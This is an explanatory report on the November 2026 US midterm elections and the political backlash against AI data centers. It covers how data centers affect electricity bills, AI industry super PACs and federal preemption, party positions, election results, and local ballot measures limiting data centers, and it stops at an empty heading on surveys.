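# The November 2026 US midterms and the backlash against AI and data centers

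## AI, data centers and the two parties before the vote

The United States holds midterm elections halfway through each president's four-year term. On November 3, 2026, voters elected all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the 100 senators, and many states also elected governors. Republicans, the party of President Donald Trump, lost their majorities in both chambers of Congress to the Democrats. AI figured in the campaign mostly through data centers, the buildings that house its computers, and their effect on electricity bills, but also through the money that technology companies and their owners put into the races.

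The majority party in a chamber chooses the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing, and its leaders largely control which bills reach a vote. Committees can also investigate companies and the administration and issue subpoenas, which are legally binding orders to testify or hand over documents. A majority cannot make law alone, since the president may veto a bill and most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate. It has even less power over data centers. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told NPR that the federal government has little part in permitting them. States, counties and towns issue the permits. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that races for governor accordingly drew about $32 million of the more than $45 million that NPR counted in ads mentioning data centers from January to August.

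### What a data center is and why neighbors object

A data center is a building full of computers that train AI models or run online services, including AI. Proposed sites can need from hundreds of megawatts to several gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Data centers used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024. Their consumption had more than doubled in five years, and forecasters expect their share to reach 9 to 17% by 2030.

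Neighbors complain most often about power bills, but they also object to the water used for cooling, which can be substantial, and to equipment that hums day and night. The sites also take up farmland. The proposed Stratos center in Utah would cover about 40,000 acres. Many states grant tax breaks to these projects even though they employ few people once construction ends. Opponents stalled or blocked at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to one count reported by Spotlight PA (2026).

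Some of the anger at data centers is about AI itself. West, in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), argues that people who fear for their jobs or distrust technology billionaires have no obvious way to stop an AI product, but they can fight the local permit a data center needs. If so, a vote against a data center may be about power bills, wells, or AI in general, and no one can tell which from the ballot.

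### How a data center can raise a household's bill

In *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay* (2026), Ted Kury of the University of Florida describes the three steps state regulators use to set most household electricity rates. They add up what the utility spends, divide the total among groups of customers, and set prices that recover each group's share. The second step is the difficult one. If a data center needs a 50-yard line to the nearest substation, it plainly should pay for the line. But if the substation itself needs an upgrade, or the utility needs another power plant, the new equipment becomes part of a grid that everyone uses, so everyone will probably share the cost.

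Suppose a utility spends $200 million a year on its lines and plants and sells 2 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh). It charges 10 cents per kWh, so a household using 10,000 kWh a year pays $1,000. A data center then opens, uses another 0.5 billion kWh a year, and requires new lines and plants costing $80 million a year. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Invented case | Yearly cost to share | kWh sharing it | Price per kWh | Household's yearly bill |
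|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $200 million | 2.0 billion | 10 cents | $1,000 |
| Everyone shares the new cost | $280 million | 2.5 billion | 11.2 cents | $1,120 |
| The data center pays its own $80 million | $200 million | 2.0 billion | 10 cents | $1,000 |
| Everyone shares, but the new cost is only $30 million | $230 million | 2.5 billion | 9.2 cents | $920 |
| The utility builds, but the data center never opens | $280 million | 2.0 billion | 14 cents | $1,400 |

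When everyone shares the $80 million, the data center pays $56 million and the other customers pay $24 million. The other customers pay nothing extra if the data center covers the full cost it causes. They pay less than before if serving the data center costs less per kWh than the old average, because it then helps pay for existing equipment. An empty site is the worst outcome for households, and it is a real risk because developers often apply to several utilities at once before choosing a location. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) identifies this practice as a source of inflated demand forecasts.

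Up to 2024, data centers seem on average to have lowered household electricity rates. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) compares states and estimates that each 10% increase in data center capacity cut residential prices by about 0.4%. Because developers may choose states where power is already cheap, the study uses the length of each state's highways in the 1947 interstate plan to predict where data centers would go. Watten and colleagues argue that the plan has no other link to today's power prices after controlling for population and income. Highway length is a fairly weak predictor, though a test designed for weak predictors also ruled out a price increase. Two of the three authors work at EPRI, a research institute that utilities fund. More important for 2026, the data stop in 2024, and Watten and colleagues warn that supply shortages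 could reverse the result.

Shortages did follow in PJM, the grid and power market that runs from New Jersey to Illinois and includes Pennsylvania and Ohio. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in later years, and utilities pass those "capacity" charges on to customers. PJM's independent market monitor attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centers (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). A month later, data centers were reported to account for 9% of PJM's total wholesale costs so far in 2026 (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). Both figures can be right because capacity is only one part of the wholesale cost, and the auctions include charges that customers had not yet paid.

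Even if data centers keep a promise to pay for new power lines, they can still raise household bills by pushing up wholesale prices. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled the Texas grid in 2030 with all 371 announced data center projects running. Household costs in the peak season rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, or about $16 a month for a household using 1,000 kWh. About 68% of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and 32% from charges for transmission lines. When the model allowed new gas plants beside the data centers, the increase fell to 0.92 cents. Developers will surely not build everything they announce, but even a quarter of the load added 0.67 cents through wholesale prices alone. A data center therefore pays its own way only if it brings new supply as well as paying for its connection.

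The complaint about bills had a solid basis in the PJM states by 2026, but it is a much weaker explanation of why rates had risen nationwide over the previous decade.

### Super PACs and preemption

The technology industry's political spending was mostly aimed at influencing AI regulation. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. It reports to the Federal Election Commission what it spends for or against a candidate, as independent expenditures. Leading the Future, a network funded mainly by the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the president of OpenAI, wants light regulation and one national AI rulebook. Public First, a rival network with backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

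A national rulebook would rely on preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The AI industry argues that fifty sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Opponents argue that preemption can remove state protections without replacing them with anything as strong. Much of the dispute is therefore about what Congress would replace state laws with. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year override of state laws on AI development. A safety group objected that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators produced a draft that also overrode state AI laws, but it gave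 AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Preemption of this kind has little to do with zoning or electricity rates. A voter angry about a substation and a donor worried about state rules for AI models were fighting over different laws, even when they backed opposing candidates in the same race.

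### Where the parties stood

Trump wanted data centers built quickly. On August 31, 2026, he wrote on Truth Social that communities should refuse them only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor" (Herrington 2026, *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up*). In July he had called their taxes and jobs "LIQUID GOLD" for the states, but added that data centers "must pay for their own Water and Power" (Griffing 2026, *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers*). Seven large technology companies had already signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March, promising to cover the full cost of their energy and infrastructure. Critics said nothing enforced the pledge (E&E News, *Data center moratorium a fault line in Dem primaries*). Trump also courted technology leaders at the White House and presented AI as a pillar of economic growth. His closeness to them fit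 the Democrats' campaign message about high prices and favors for the president's friends.

In Congress, the parties differed most on data centers. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member on AI policy from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security.

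Republicans in difficult races differed from their colleagues in Washington on data centers. Mike Rogers, running for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a one-year pause on new ones, and Stacy Garrity, running for governor of Pennsylvania, wanted an indefinite pause. NOTUS's *Trump's Call to 'Let Data Reign' Clashes with Republicans' Caution* reports that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had once offered the industry tax incentives, was also pushing for a pause. Vice President JD Vance tried to reconcile the two positions by attributing nearly all of the backlash to places where bills had gone up. The Republican strategist Doug Heye thought Trump was right on the substance and doubted that the issue would matter much compared with the president's approval rating.

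Democrats agreed that data centers should pay more but disagreed about whether to halt their construction. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium, a temporary legal halt to construction. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia feared that a halt would signal that the US was giving up its lead. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called the idea "China First" (Washington Examiner, *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Democrats had reason to be cautious because some construction unions wanted the jobs and the industry had spent millions attacking its opponents. Even so, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first statewide moratorium, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who had until then broadly supported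 data centers, imposed new rules by executive order.

Voters seem to have pushed many candidates to take up data centers. William Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House primary in Michigan, had not planned to run on the issue. In OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026), he says that developers proposed four data centers in the district after he declared his candidacy, and people kept bringing them up.

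Congress came closest to acting with the Ratepayer Protection Act, sponsored in the Senate by Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican in a close race. The bill required state regulators to consider whether large users should bear the added cost of power infrastructure, but did not require them to charge anybody, according to KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*. The House passed it by a wide margin. Senate Democrats said it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Only four of them voted for it when it failed to advance, 57 to 43.

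### From the first AI super PAC to election day

- August 2025: Leading the Future launches as the first large AI super PAC.
- November 2025: Democrat Abigail Spanberger wins the governorship of Virginia, the world's largest data center market, in a landslide. Utility costs played a key role, according to a CNBC report cited in Building Design+Construction's *Data center backlash building from both sides of the political spectrum*.
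- December 2025: Democrats in Congress start testing data centers as a line of attack on Trump, according to Axios' *Democrats target data centers in AI fight* (2025). Two prominent Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, are already voicing doubts.
- March 2026: Technology companies sign the White House pledge. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez call for a national moratorium.
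- June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan release their preemption draft.
- July 2026: Trump attacks New York's moratorium. Protesters rally against data centers across the country on July 18.
- August 2026: PJM asks federal regulators to let it cut power during grid emergencies to large new users that bring no supply of their own, a plan outlined in Chilsen (2026), in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*. Trump publishes his "backwards and poor" post on August 31.
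- September 2026: The House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act. The Senate blocks it on September 17 and again on September 30.
- November 3, 2026: Election day.

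## What the election returns show

Democrats won at least 260 of the 435 House seats and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Two House districts in Louisiana go to runoffs in December. The national vote totals below are as of December 5, 2026, and could still shift by a fraction of a point.

| Body | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives | 220 Republicans, 215 Democrats (elected in 2024) | 260 Democrats, 173 Republicans, 2 undecided |
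| Senate | 53 Republicans, 47 Democrats | 56 Democrats, 44 Republicans |
| Governorships | 26 Republicans, 24 Democrats | 30 Democrats, 20 Republicans |
| State legislative chambers | 57 Republican, 39 Democratic, 3 other | 51 Democratic, 46 Republican, 2 other |

The count of Senate Democrats includes two independents who caucus with them. The "other" chambers are the Alaska House and Senate, which bipartisan coalitions control, and the Minnesota House, which was tied before the election.

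### The House

Democratic candidates for the House won 56.3% of the national vote and Republicans 42.1%. In 2024 Republicans led 49.8% to 47.2%, so the margin shifted nearly 17 points toward Democrats in two years. Polling averages on election day had Democrats ahead by only about 8.6 points. Uncontested seats make the national House vote an imperfect gauge, because a party gets no votes where it runs no candidate, but they can't account for a swing of this size.

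The number of seats gained in each state is a poor guide to where opinion moved most, because votes turned into seats very unevenly. Democrats won 52.6% of the House vote in Texas but only 14 of its 38 seats, on a map that Republicans had redrawn in 2025. In North Carolina they gained seven seats, more than in any other state. In South Carolina, Democratic candidates for the state house won slightly more votes than Republicans statewide, but Republicans kept 79 of the 124 seats.

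Some House races took weeks to settle. Democrats reached 258 seats on November 22, when Chuck Hubbard defeated Representative Virginia Foxx in North Carolina, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). They then won the undecided races in Minnesota and Tennessee.

### Senate seats and governorships that changed hands

By the morning after the election, Democrats had flipped Senate seats in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas (Mesa, 2026, *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*). All seven results stood. Democrats added Mississippi and Alaska later in the month, for a total of nine. No Senate seat or governorship went from a Democrat to a Republican.

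| State | Office | Democratic winner | Leading Republican | Margin in points | 2024 presidential result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Senate | Mary Peltola | Dan Sullivan* | 4.3 | Trump +13 |
| Alaska | Governor | Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins | Bernadette Wilson | 23.2 | Trump +13 |
| Georgia | Governor | Keisha Lance Bottoms | Rick Jackson | 8.7 | Trump +2 |
| Iowa | Senate | Josh Turek | Ashley Hinson | 4.2 | Trump +13 |
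| Iowa | Governor | Rob Sand | Zach Lahn | 11.1 | Trump +13 |
| Kansas | Senate | Adam Hamilton | Roger Marshall* | 5.4 | Trump +16 |
| Maine | Senate | Troy Jackson | Susan Collins* | 5.7 | Harris +7 |
| Mississippi | Senate | Scott Colom | Cindy Hyde-Smith* | 0.8 | Trump +23 |
| Nevada | Governor | Aaron Ford | Joe Lombardo* | 7.6 | Trump +3 |
| North Carolina | Senate | Roy Cooper | Michael Whatley | 19.7 | Trump +3 |
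| Ohio | Senate | Sherrod Brown | Jon Husted* | 5.3 | Trump +11 |
| Ohio | Governor | Amy Acton | Vivek Ramaswamy | 8.3 | Trump +11 |
| South Carolina | Senate | Annie Andrews | Darline Graham* | 4.5 | Trump +18 |
| Texas | Senate | James Talarico | Ken Paxton | 12.1 | Trump +14 |
| Texas | Governor | Gina Hinojosa | Greg Abbott* | 7.1 | Trump +14 |

An asterisk marks an incumbent. Kreiss-Tomkins' margin in Alaska is misleading, since three Republicans split almost half the vote between them.

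In eight of the nine Senate states, the margin moved toward the Democrats by 16 to 26 points compared with the 2024 presidential race. The exception was Maine, where Jackson won by slightly less than Kamala Harris had. That seat flipped because Collins no longer ran far enough ahead of her party to win in a Democratic-leaning state. Kansas elected a Democratic senator for the first time since 1932, and Texas for the first time since 1988.

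The Associated Press called the Alaska race for Peltola on November 17, two weeks after the election, according to *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026). Alaska uses ranked-choice voting, in which officials eliminate the weakest candidates and transfer their votes if nobody has a majority of first choices. Peltola narrowly won a majority of first choices. The certified count was 144,486 votes (50.14%) for her and 131,965 for Senator Dan Sullivan, according to *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* (Gooding, 2026). A second candidate named Dan Sullivan was also on the ballot, which some Republicans saw as a trick to confuse the senator's supporters, but he received fewer than 5,000 votes, less than Peltola's margin of 12,521.

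Alaska certified its midterm election on November 23, two days ahead of its target. A Justice Department lawsuit and criminal investigations had for a time put the certification in doubt, according to Stone (2026) in *Alaska certifies midterm election, starting the clock for challenges and recounts*. Candidates had until December 3 to contest the result in court.

Mississippi was closer. Two days after the election, Colom, the Democrat, led by 1,724 votes with about 95% counted. The state has no recount procedure, so a losing candidate can only turn to the US Senate or a federal court (Skinner 2026, *Scott Colom vs. Cindy Hyde-Smith*). By November 9 the lead had grown to a little over 2,500 (Skinner 2026, *Colom vs. Hyde-Smith*). Two days later, *Mississippi US Senate seat flips as Scott Colom tops incumbent Cindy Hyde-Smith* (Richardson 2026) reported Colom's victory. He finished with 49.4%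 to Hyde-Smith's 48.5%, with 2.1% going to an independent, and is the state's first Black senator since 1881.

The governorships may matter more for data centers than the seats in Congress, because states issue permits for them. Democrats now hold 30 governorships, their most since 1992. Kathy Hochul of New York and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who had both recently restricted data centers, won reelection by about 20 points and more than 22 points respectively, though neither had been in much danger of losing.

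### State legislatures

Democrats took 11 legislative chambers from Republicans and won the tied Minnesota House. The 11 were both chambers in Arizona, New Hampshire and Wisconsin, the lower houses of Georgia, Michigan, North Carolina and Texas, and the Pennsylvania Senate. Several of the new majorities are thin, including those in the Georgia House (92 to 88) and the Pennsylvania Senate (26 to 24).

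Texas was one of the surprises, because forecasters had rated its state house as likely to stay Republican. One of the seats that flipped was District 118 in San Antonio, which Kristian Carranza lost by 3.5 points in 2024 and won by a wide margin in 2026, according to *RFS election results* (Litman, 2026). The update comes from Run for Something, a group that recruits young progressives for state and local office and includes Carranza among its candidates.

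A party that controls one chamber can block a bill, but it usually needs both chambers and the governorship to pass one. Democrats newly hold all three in Arizona, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. In Texas and Georgia they hold the governorship and the lower house, while Republicans keep the state senate, so any law on data centers there will need votes from both parties.

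Democrats gained a net total of about 600 state legislative seats nationwide, the largest shift since Republicans' gains in 2010. They added at least one seat in every lower chamber that held elections, including those of Wyoming and North Dakota.

### Earlier midterms

The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since 1946 except those of 1998 and 2002. Political scientists usually explain this by saying that the president's opponents are angrier and turn out more reliably, that some voters want a check on the White House, and that others blame the president for the economy.

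| Midterm | President | House seats lost by the president's party | Senate seats lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Clinton (Democrat) | 54 | 8 |
| 2006 | Bush (Republican) | 30 | 6 |
| 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 63 | 6 |
| 2018 | Trump (Republican) | 40 | gained 2 |
| 2026 | Trump (Republican) | 45 to 47 | 9 |
| Average, 1946 to 2022 | | about 25 | about 4 |

Tallies differ by a seat or two depending on how they treat vacancies and party switches.

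More than half of the Republican loss in the House is thus about what any president's party might expect. The returns don't show that AI, or any other single cause, accounts for the other 20 or so seats. The president's party also had large losses in earlier midterms: Democrats lost 63 seats in 2010, when few people had heard of data centers, and Republicans lost 40 under Trump in 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT.

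Seat losses also depend on how many seats a party has to defend. Republicans defended 22 of the 35 Senate seats on the ballot in 2026, whereas Democrats defended most of those up in 2018, which largely explains why Republicans gained Senate seats in 2018 and lost nine in 2026. The House vote is a fairer comparison. Democrats led by 14 points, the largest lead for either party since 1974, just after the Watergate scandal forced Richard Nixon from office. In the wave elections of 2006, 2010 and 2018, the winning party led by roughly 7 to 9 points.

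2026 was unusual even for a bad midterm. ABC News attributed this to anger over high prices and the Iran war and to concern about corruption. That is a reporter's interpretation, and vote totals can't confirm or refute it.

### How much AI would have had to matter

The margins allow a rough calculation of how large an effect AI would have needed to change who won. In Mississippi, the result would have reversed if about one voter in 250 had switched from Colom to Hyde-Smith. Probably a dozen issues moved that many voters there, and any issue that did was decisive. In the Texas Senate race, about one voter in 16 would have had to switch.

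Control of the Senate is a harder test. Republicans lost nine seats and needed to save six of them to keep control, because Vice President JD Vance would have broken ties in a 50-50 Senate. The six closest losses were in Mississippi, Iowa, Alaska, South Carolina, Ohio and Kansas. A uniform shift of about 5.5 points in the margin would have saved all six, which would have required nearly 3% of voters in each state to switch to the Republican. An issue that only brought new voters to the polls would have had to reach about twice as many people, since a switched vote adds to one side and subtracts from the other. It isn't impossible for one issue to have that large an effect, but it seems unlikely that data centers did in six states as different as Alaska and Mississippi.

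The breadth of the swing also points to a mainly national cause, since Democrats gained almost everywhere while data center construction is concentrated in certain states and counties. But data centers could have moved votes nationally too, because people who live nowhere near one still pay power bills and see political ads.

Some voters also split their tickets. South Carolina elected a Democratic senator by 4.5 points and a Republican governor, Alan Wilson, by almost exactly the same margin. People who voted in both races faced the same power prices in each, so the nine-point difference must be due to something about the candidates or their campaigns, possibly including what they said about data centers.

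Three Republicans who called for a pause on data center construction also lost. Stacy Garrity lost to Shapiro in Pennsylvania, Mike Rogers lost the Michigan Senate race by about 7 points, and Abbott lost in Texas. Voters may not have cared much about the issue, or they may have cared but not trusted Republicans on it. All three candidates might also have done worse without promising a pause.

A candidate's platform doesn't show which issue won votes either. In Alabama, Jared Sluss unseated a Republican state senator by around 600 votes after running on health care, lower costs and "people over data centers", according to Litman, whose group supported him. The result doesn't show how much each of those three issues mattered. Peltola talked about villages in northwest Alaska where households pay $1,500 a month for electricity, as Hanson reported. Remote Alaskan villages had very expensive power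 long before the AI boom, mostly because they burn diesel that has to be shipped in, so even a vote cast over an electricity bill may have nothing to do with AI.

Precinct results, which give the count for each polling place, could show whether the swing was larger near proposed data centers. They don't show how individuals voted, because the ballot is secret. Developers look for cheap land and good transmission lines, often on the edges of growing suburbs, where the electorate may be changing for other reasons. An unusually large swing near a proposed site would suggest that the data center affected the vote, but it wouldn't prove that people switched because of it.

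## Local ballot measures on data centers

Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks US elections, counted 41 local measures on data centers in ten states on November 3. The side that wanted to limit data centers won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). That side had also won all six such votes earlier in the year. No state held a statewide vote on data centers.

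Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures and Illinois had seven. Wilmington, Ohio, voted on four at once, so the 41 measures come from 38 places, most of them small. The table sorts the measures by what they would have done.

| Kind of measure | Number | Where | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial ban | 17 | Ohio (11), Kansas (3), California, Florida, Maine | All passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | All passed |
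| New zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Both passed |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Both passed |
| Financial guarantee in return for tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Passed |
| Permission or terms for a particular site | 6 | Wilmington (4) and Ashville, Ohio; Boulder City, Nevada | All failed |
| Advisory question against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Both passed |
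| Advisory question in favor of data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | All failed |
| Review requirement for certain developments | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Failed |

The nine advisory votes show officials what residents want but do not bind them. The binding measures to limit data centers range from a permanent ban to a requirement that developers back their promises with money.

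Ballotpedia's tally is also incomplete. It lists four measures in Maine, but at least eight towns there approved bans or moratoria that day, according to The Maine Monitor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*. Adding the other four would make the count at least 44 of 45.

### Ohio's 25-megawatt bans

A group called Conserve Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centers with a peak load above 25 megawatts, which would rule out most modern ones, according to Henry's *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers*. The group did not collect the 413,487 signatures it needed by July 1, so Ohio did not vote on the statewide ban. Nine Ohio communities then passed local versions of the same ban, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*.

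Trenton, one of the nine, passed its ban by 80% to 20%. The organizers hope to keep out an 18-building Amazon campus. The ban probably won't affect a four-building Amazon campus already under construction nearby, according to *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026). New local rules usually can't stop a project that already has its permits, so a ban matters most where the developer doesn't have permits yet. Sunbury and Pataskala wrote their bans into their city charters, which makes the bans harder to undo because a council can't amend the charter without another popular vote.

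Voters in Piqua banned data centers by about 2 to 1. They also voted out the mayor, the vice mayor and a third commissioner for backing a data center for Meta a year earlier, according to The Highland County Press. No other politician's defeat that day was so directly linked to a data center. But the commissioners had approved the project themselves, and members of Congress don't approve such projects.

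Some opponents of data centers had concerns other than the price of electricity. In June, Smartland Energy proposed a 150-megawatt gas plant outside Upper Sandusky, a city of fewer than 7,000 people, to sell power directly to a data center next door. A data center with its own power supply should raise other people's bills much less, but Upper Sandusky voted against data centers too. Angela Huffman, a farmer who lives about 10 miles from the site and runs the advocacy group Farm Action, told the Ohio Capital Journal that her group had taken up the issue because of farmland.

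Conserve Ohio now wants a statewide vote in November 2027. Record turnout in 2026 will make that harder because Ohio requires signatures equal to a tenth of the votes cast in the last race for governor (Kasler, 2026, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*).

### Maine's 180-day moratoria

Seven of the eight Maine towns passed 180-day moratoria. State law caps moratoria at that length but lets a town renew one if the problem persists and the town is making progress on it. The pause gives local officials time to write permanent rules before an application arrives.

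A moratorium can also cover small data centers. Hollis, Maine, votes on December 8 on one that would apply to any new or expanded data center of at least 2,500 square feet, roughly the size of a large house. The town's select board lowered the threshold from 25,000 square feet the day after the November election, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026).

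North Berwick passed a permanent data center ban with 78% of the vote, without first adopting a moratorium. Oss (2026) reported in *Why North Berwick plans to skip a data center moratorium* that officials had calculated that sending an ordinance straight to the November ballot could produce a ban sooner than a moratorium would.

Some towns were acting even though they had no proposed project. Dover-Foxcroft, a conservative town in central Maine, was considering a six-month ban in September even though a data center was unlikely to come there (O'Connor, 2026, *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers*). That suggests the opposition had spread beyond people living near construction sites. The vote is also an easy one, because a town with no interested developer gives up no jobs or tax revenue by passing a ban.

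### Votes on single projects and on money

Wilmington's four votes concerned one proposed data center, worth about $6 billion. The city had rezoned four parcels for the project from rural residential to light industrial use, and residents gathered enough signatures to force a referendum. Roughly 80% voted against rezoning each parcel, which removed the zoning the project needed but did not ban data centers elsewhere in the city.

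Accounts of the vote in Ashville, Ohio, conflict. Rogelberg reported that residents voted to block a campus that was already under construction. Bonatesta reported that they rejected a resolution setting out terms for the village's negotiations with the developer, EdgeConneX. Bonatesta's account is more specific and probably correct. Rejecting the terms of a deal weakens a project but doesn't necessarily stop it.

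In Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer wants to build an $8 billion, 800-megawatt data center campus on the site of a former General Motors plant. Residents passed a measure that requires voter approval for any project on the site costing more than $450 million. They will therefore vote again if the plan goes ahead, and someone undecided about the data center could reasonably have voted for the measure.

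In Perry, a village in northeastern Ohio, more than 87% of voters backed a measure requiring developers who want certain tax breaks to provide a financial guarantee, so that the village gets its money if the promised tax revenue doesn't appear. The measure was among the mildest on data centers and won by one of the largest margins reported anywhere. The vote doesn't show how many villagers want no data centers.

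### The Kansas bans in court

Emporia, El Dorado and Ottawa all passed partial bans, and each had to go through the courts to get a vote. Kansas law lets citizens propose ordinances by petition, but only on "legislative" matters, meaning general policy. They can't use a petition to overrule "administrative" decisions, such as how a city applies an existing policy to a particular case.

El Dorado argued that its residents' ban was administrative, but a district court disagreed in mid-August, Techstrong.it reported. In Ottawa, a residents' group sued the city for ignoring its petition to ban data centers using more than 25 megawatts. Two weeks before the election, a judge ruled that voters could decide on a ten-year ban, according to *Ottawa residents win case against city* (O'Shea Becker, 2026).

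Emporia's ban is the least secure of the three. A judge ordered the city to hold the vote, and voters approved the ban, but it can't take effect while the litigation continues.

### What belongs in the count

El Dorado's ordinance also covered certain battery storage systems. Batteries have drawn local opposition of their own, mainly over fire risk, so some people may have voted yes because of the batteries. KSHB 41's *Can Kansas voters block data centers?* describes Emporia's petition as being about "high-impact data centers".

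Redbud Consulting, which ran its own tracker, included a measure only when "the question itself is about data centers" (*Data Centers on the Ballot*). El Dorado's measure meets that criterion because it names data centers and bans them. Leaving it out would change the tally only slightly, to 39 of 40.

The vote in Harwood, North Dakota, is the only one on the list counted as a win for data centers, but it is weak evidence that residents wanted more of them. Voters there defeated a proposal to require a review of certain developments, including data centers. Ballotpedia counts this as a win for data centers because the review would have been an obstacle to building them. But the proposal covered industrial development more broadly, and people may have voted no because they thought it would burden other businesses. Applied Digital had also begun building a large data center at Harwood in 2025,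 so a new review requirement may have seemed too late.

### Did Republicans vote for limits?

The best test of whether opposition crosses party lines would compare each measure with the same precincts' votes for governor or Congress, but some of the margins are large enough to show this without that comparison. Wilmington, where 80% of voters rejected the rezoning, is the seat of Clinton County, which gave Trump about three-quarters of its vote in 2024. A cautious assumption is that 60% of the people who voted on the rezoning were Republicans. Even if everyone else voted no, they would supply only 40 of the 80 points, so at least two-thirds of the Republicans would have to have voted no as well.

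The same calculation works for Trenton, which is in a county that Trump won with just over 60%. It doesn't work for Piqua, although the surrounding county is strongly Republican, because a 2-to-1 margin would require only about 44% of Republicans to back the ban. Many more may have backed it.

In at least some conservative places, most Republicans seem to have voted against data centers. This makes the measures a weaker explanation for Democratic gains, because a Republican in Wilmington could reject the rezoning and then vote for every Republican on the same ballot. A local measure may even have made it easier for Republicans to stay loyal to the party, since they had another way to object to data centers.

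Comparing Ohio with other states gives no sign that the data center measures brought a wave of extra Democratic votes. Ohio had more than half of the measures, and its Senate race moved about 16 points toward the Democrats compared with the 2024 presidential race. Among the Senate seats that flipped, only Maine's shifted less. Mississippi, South Carolina and Alaska had no data center measures, and their shifts were larger than Ohio's. The comparison is rough, because the 18 Ohio communities that voted on data centers are too small a part of the state to settle much, and the candidates also differed.

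### How far the results apply elsewhere

These votes have an advantage over polls because people were making a decision with consequences, at least in the binding cases. They were also voting in a high-turnout general election. According to Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, a yes vote meant limiting data centers in 28 of the measures and allowing or supporting them in the other 13. Voters approved 27 of the 28 limits and rejected all 13 of the other measures, so a tendency to vote no on things people don't understand can't by itself explain the results.

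The main weakness is that the 38 places are not a representative sample of the country. In a September count of 38 measures, citizens had put 31 on the ballot by petition and local governments had referred the other seven. Wilmington's opponents gathered more than the required number of signatures, which was 35% of the turnout in the last race for governor, and a town where that many people sign a petition is not typical. In Janesville the requirement was 15%, and the petition cleared it by only 12 signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative requiring approval*.

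The tally omits failed petitions. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists one in Joplin, Missouri, that collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures it needed. Opposition may have been weaker there, or less organized. But other places dropped out for reasons that are poor evidence of public support. A judge ruled that a tax incentive in Independence, Missouri, was not open to a referendum. The council in Mason, Michigan, repealed its data center ordinance rather than put it to a vote. Ohio communities also had about 125 moratoria in force before the election, which gave residents there less reason to petition for one.

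This selection makes 40 out of 41 look more decisive than it is. A determined minority can get a question onto the ballot, and if it does so only where it expects to win, it will win nearly every time. The 80% margins are harder to explain that way, since a minority can't produce them on its own. The results are good evidence that opposition was broad in the places that voted, including some very Republican ones, but they don't show what share of Americans would vote for a ban.

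The differences in wording also make it unwise to average the margins or rank towns by how much they dislike data centers. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 66% to 34% to require voter approval for certain tax-financing districts with projected costs of $10 million or more. The campaign was about a data center, but the rule also applies to other development. The measure's smaller margin could reflect its wording, the lower turnout of a spring election, or a more divided town.

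## What surveys and exit polls say about voters' reasons

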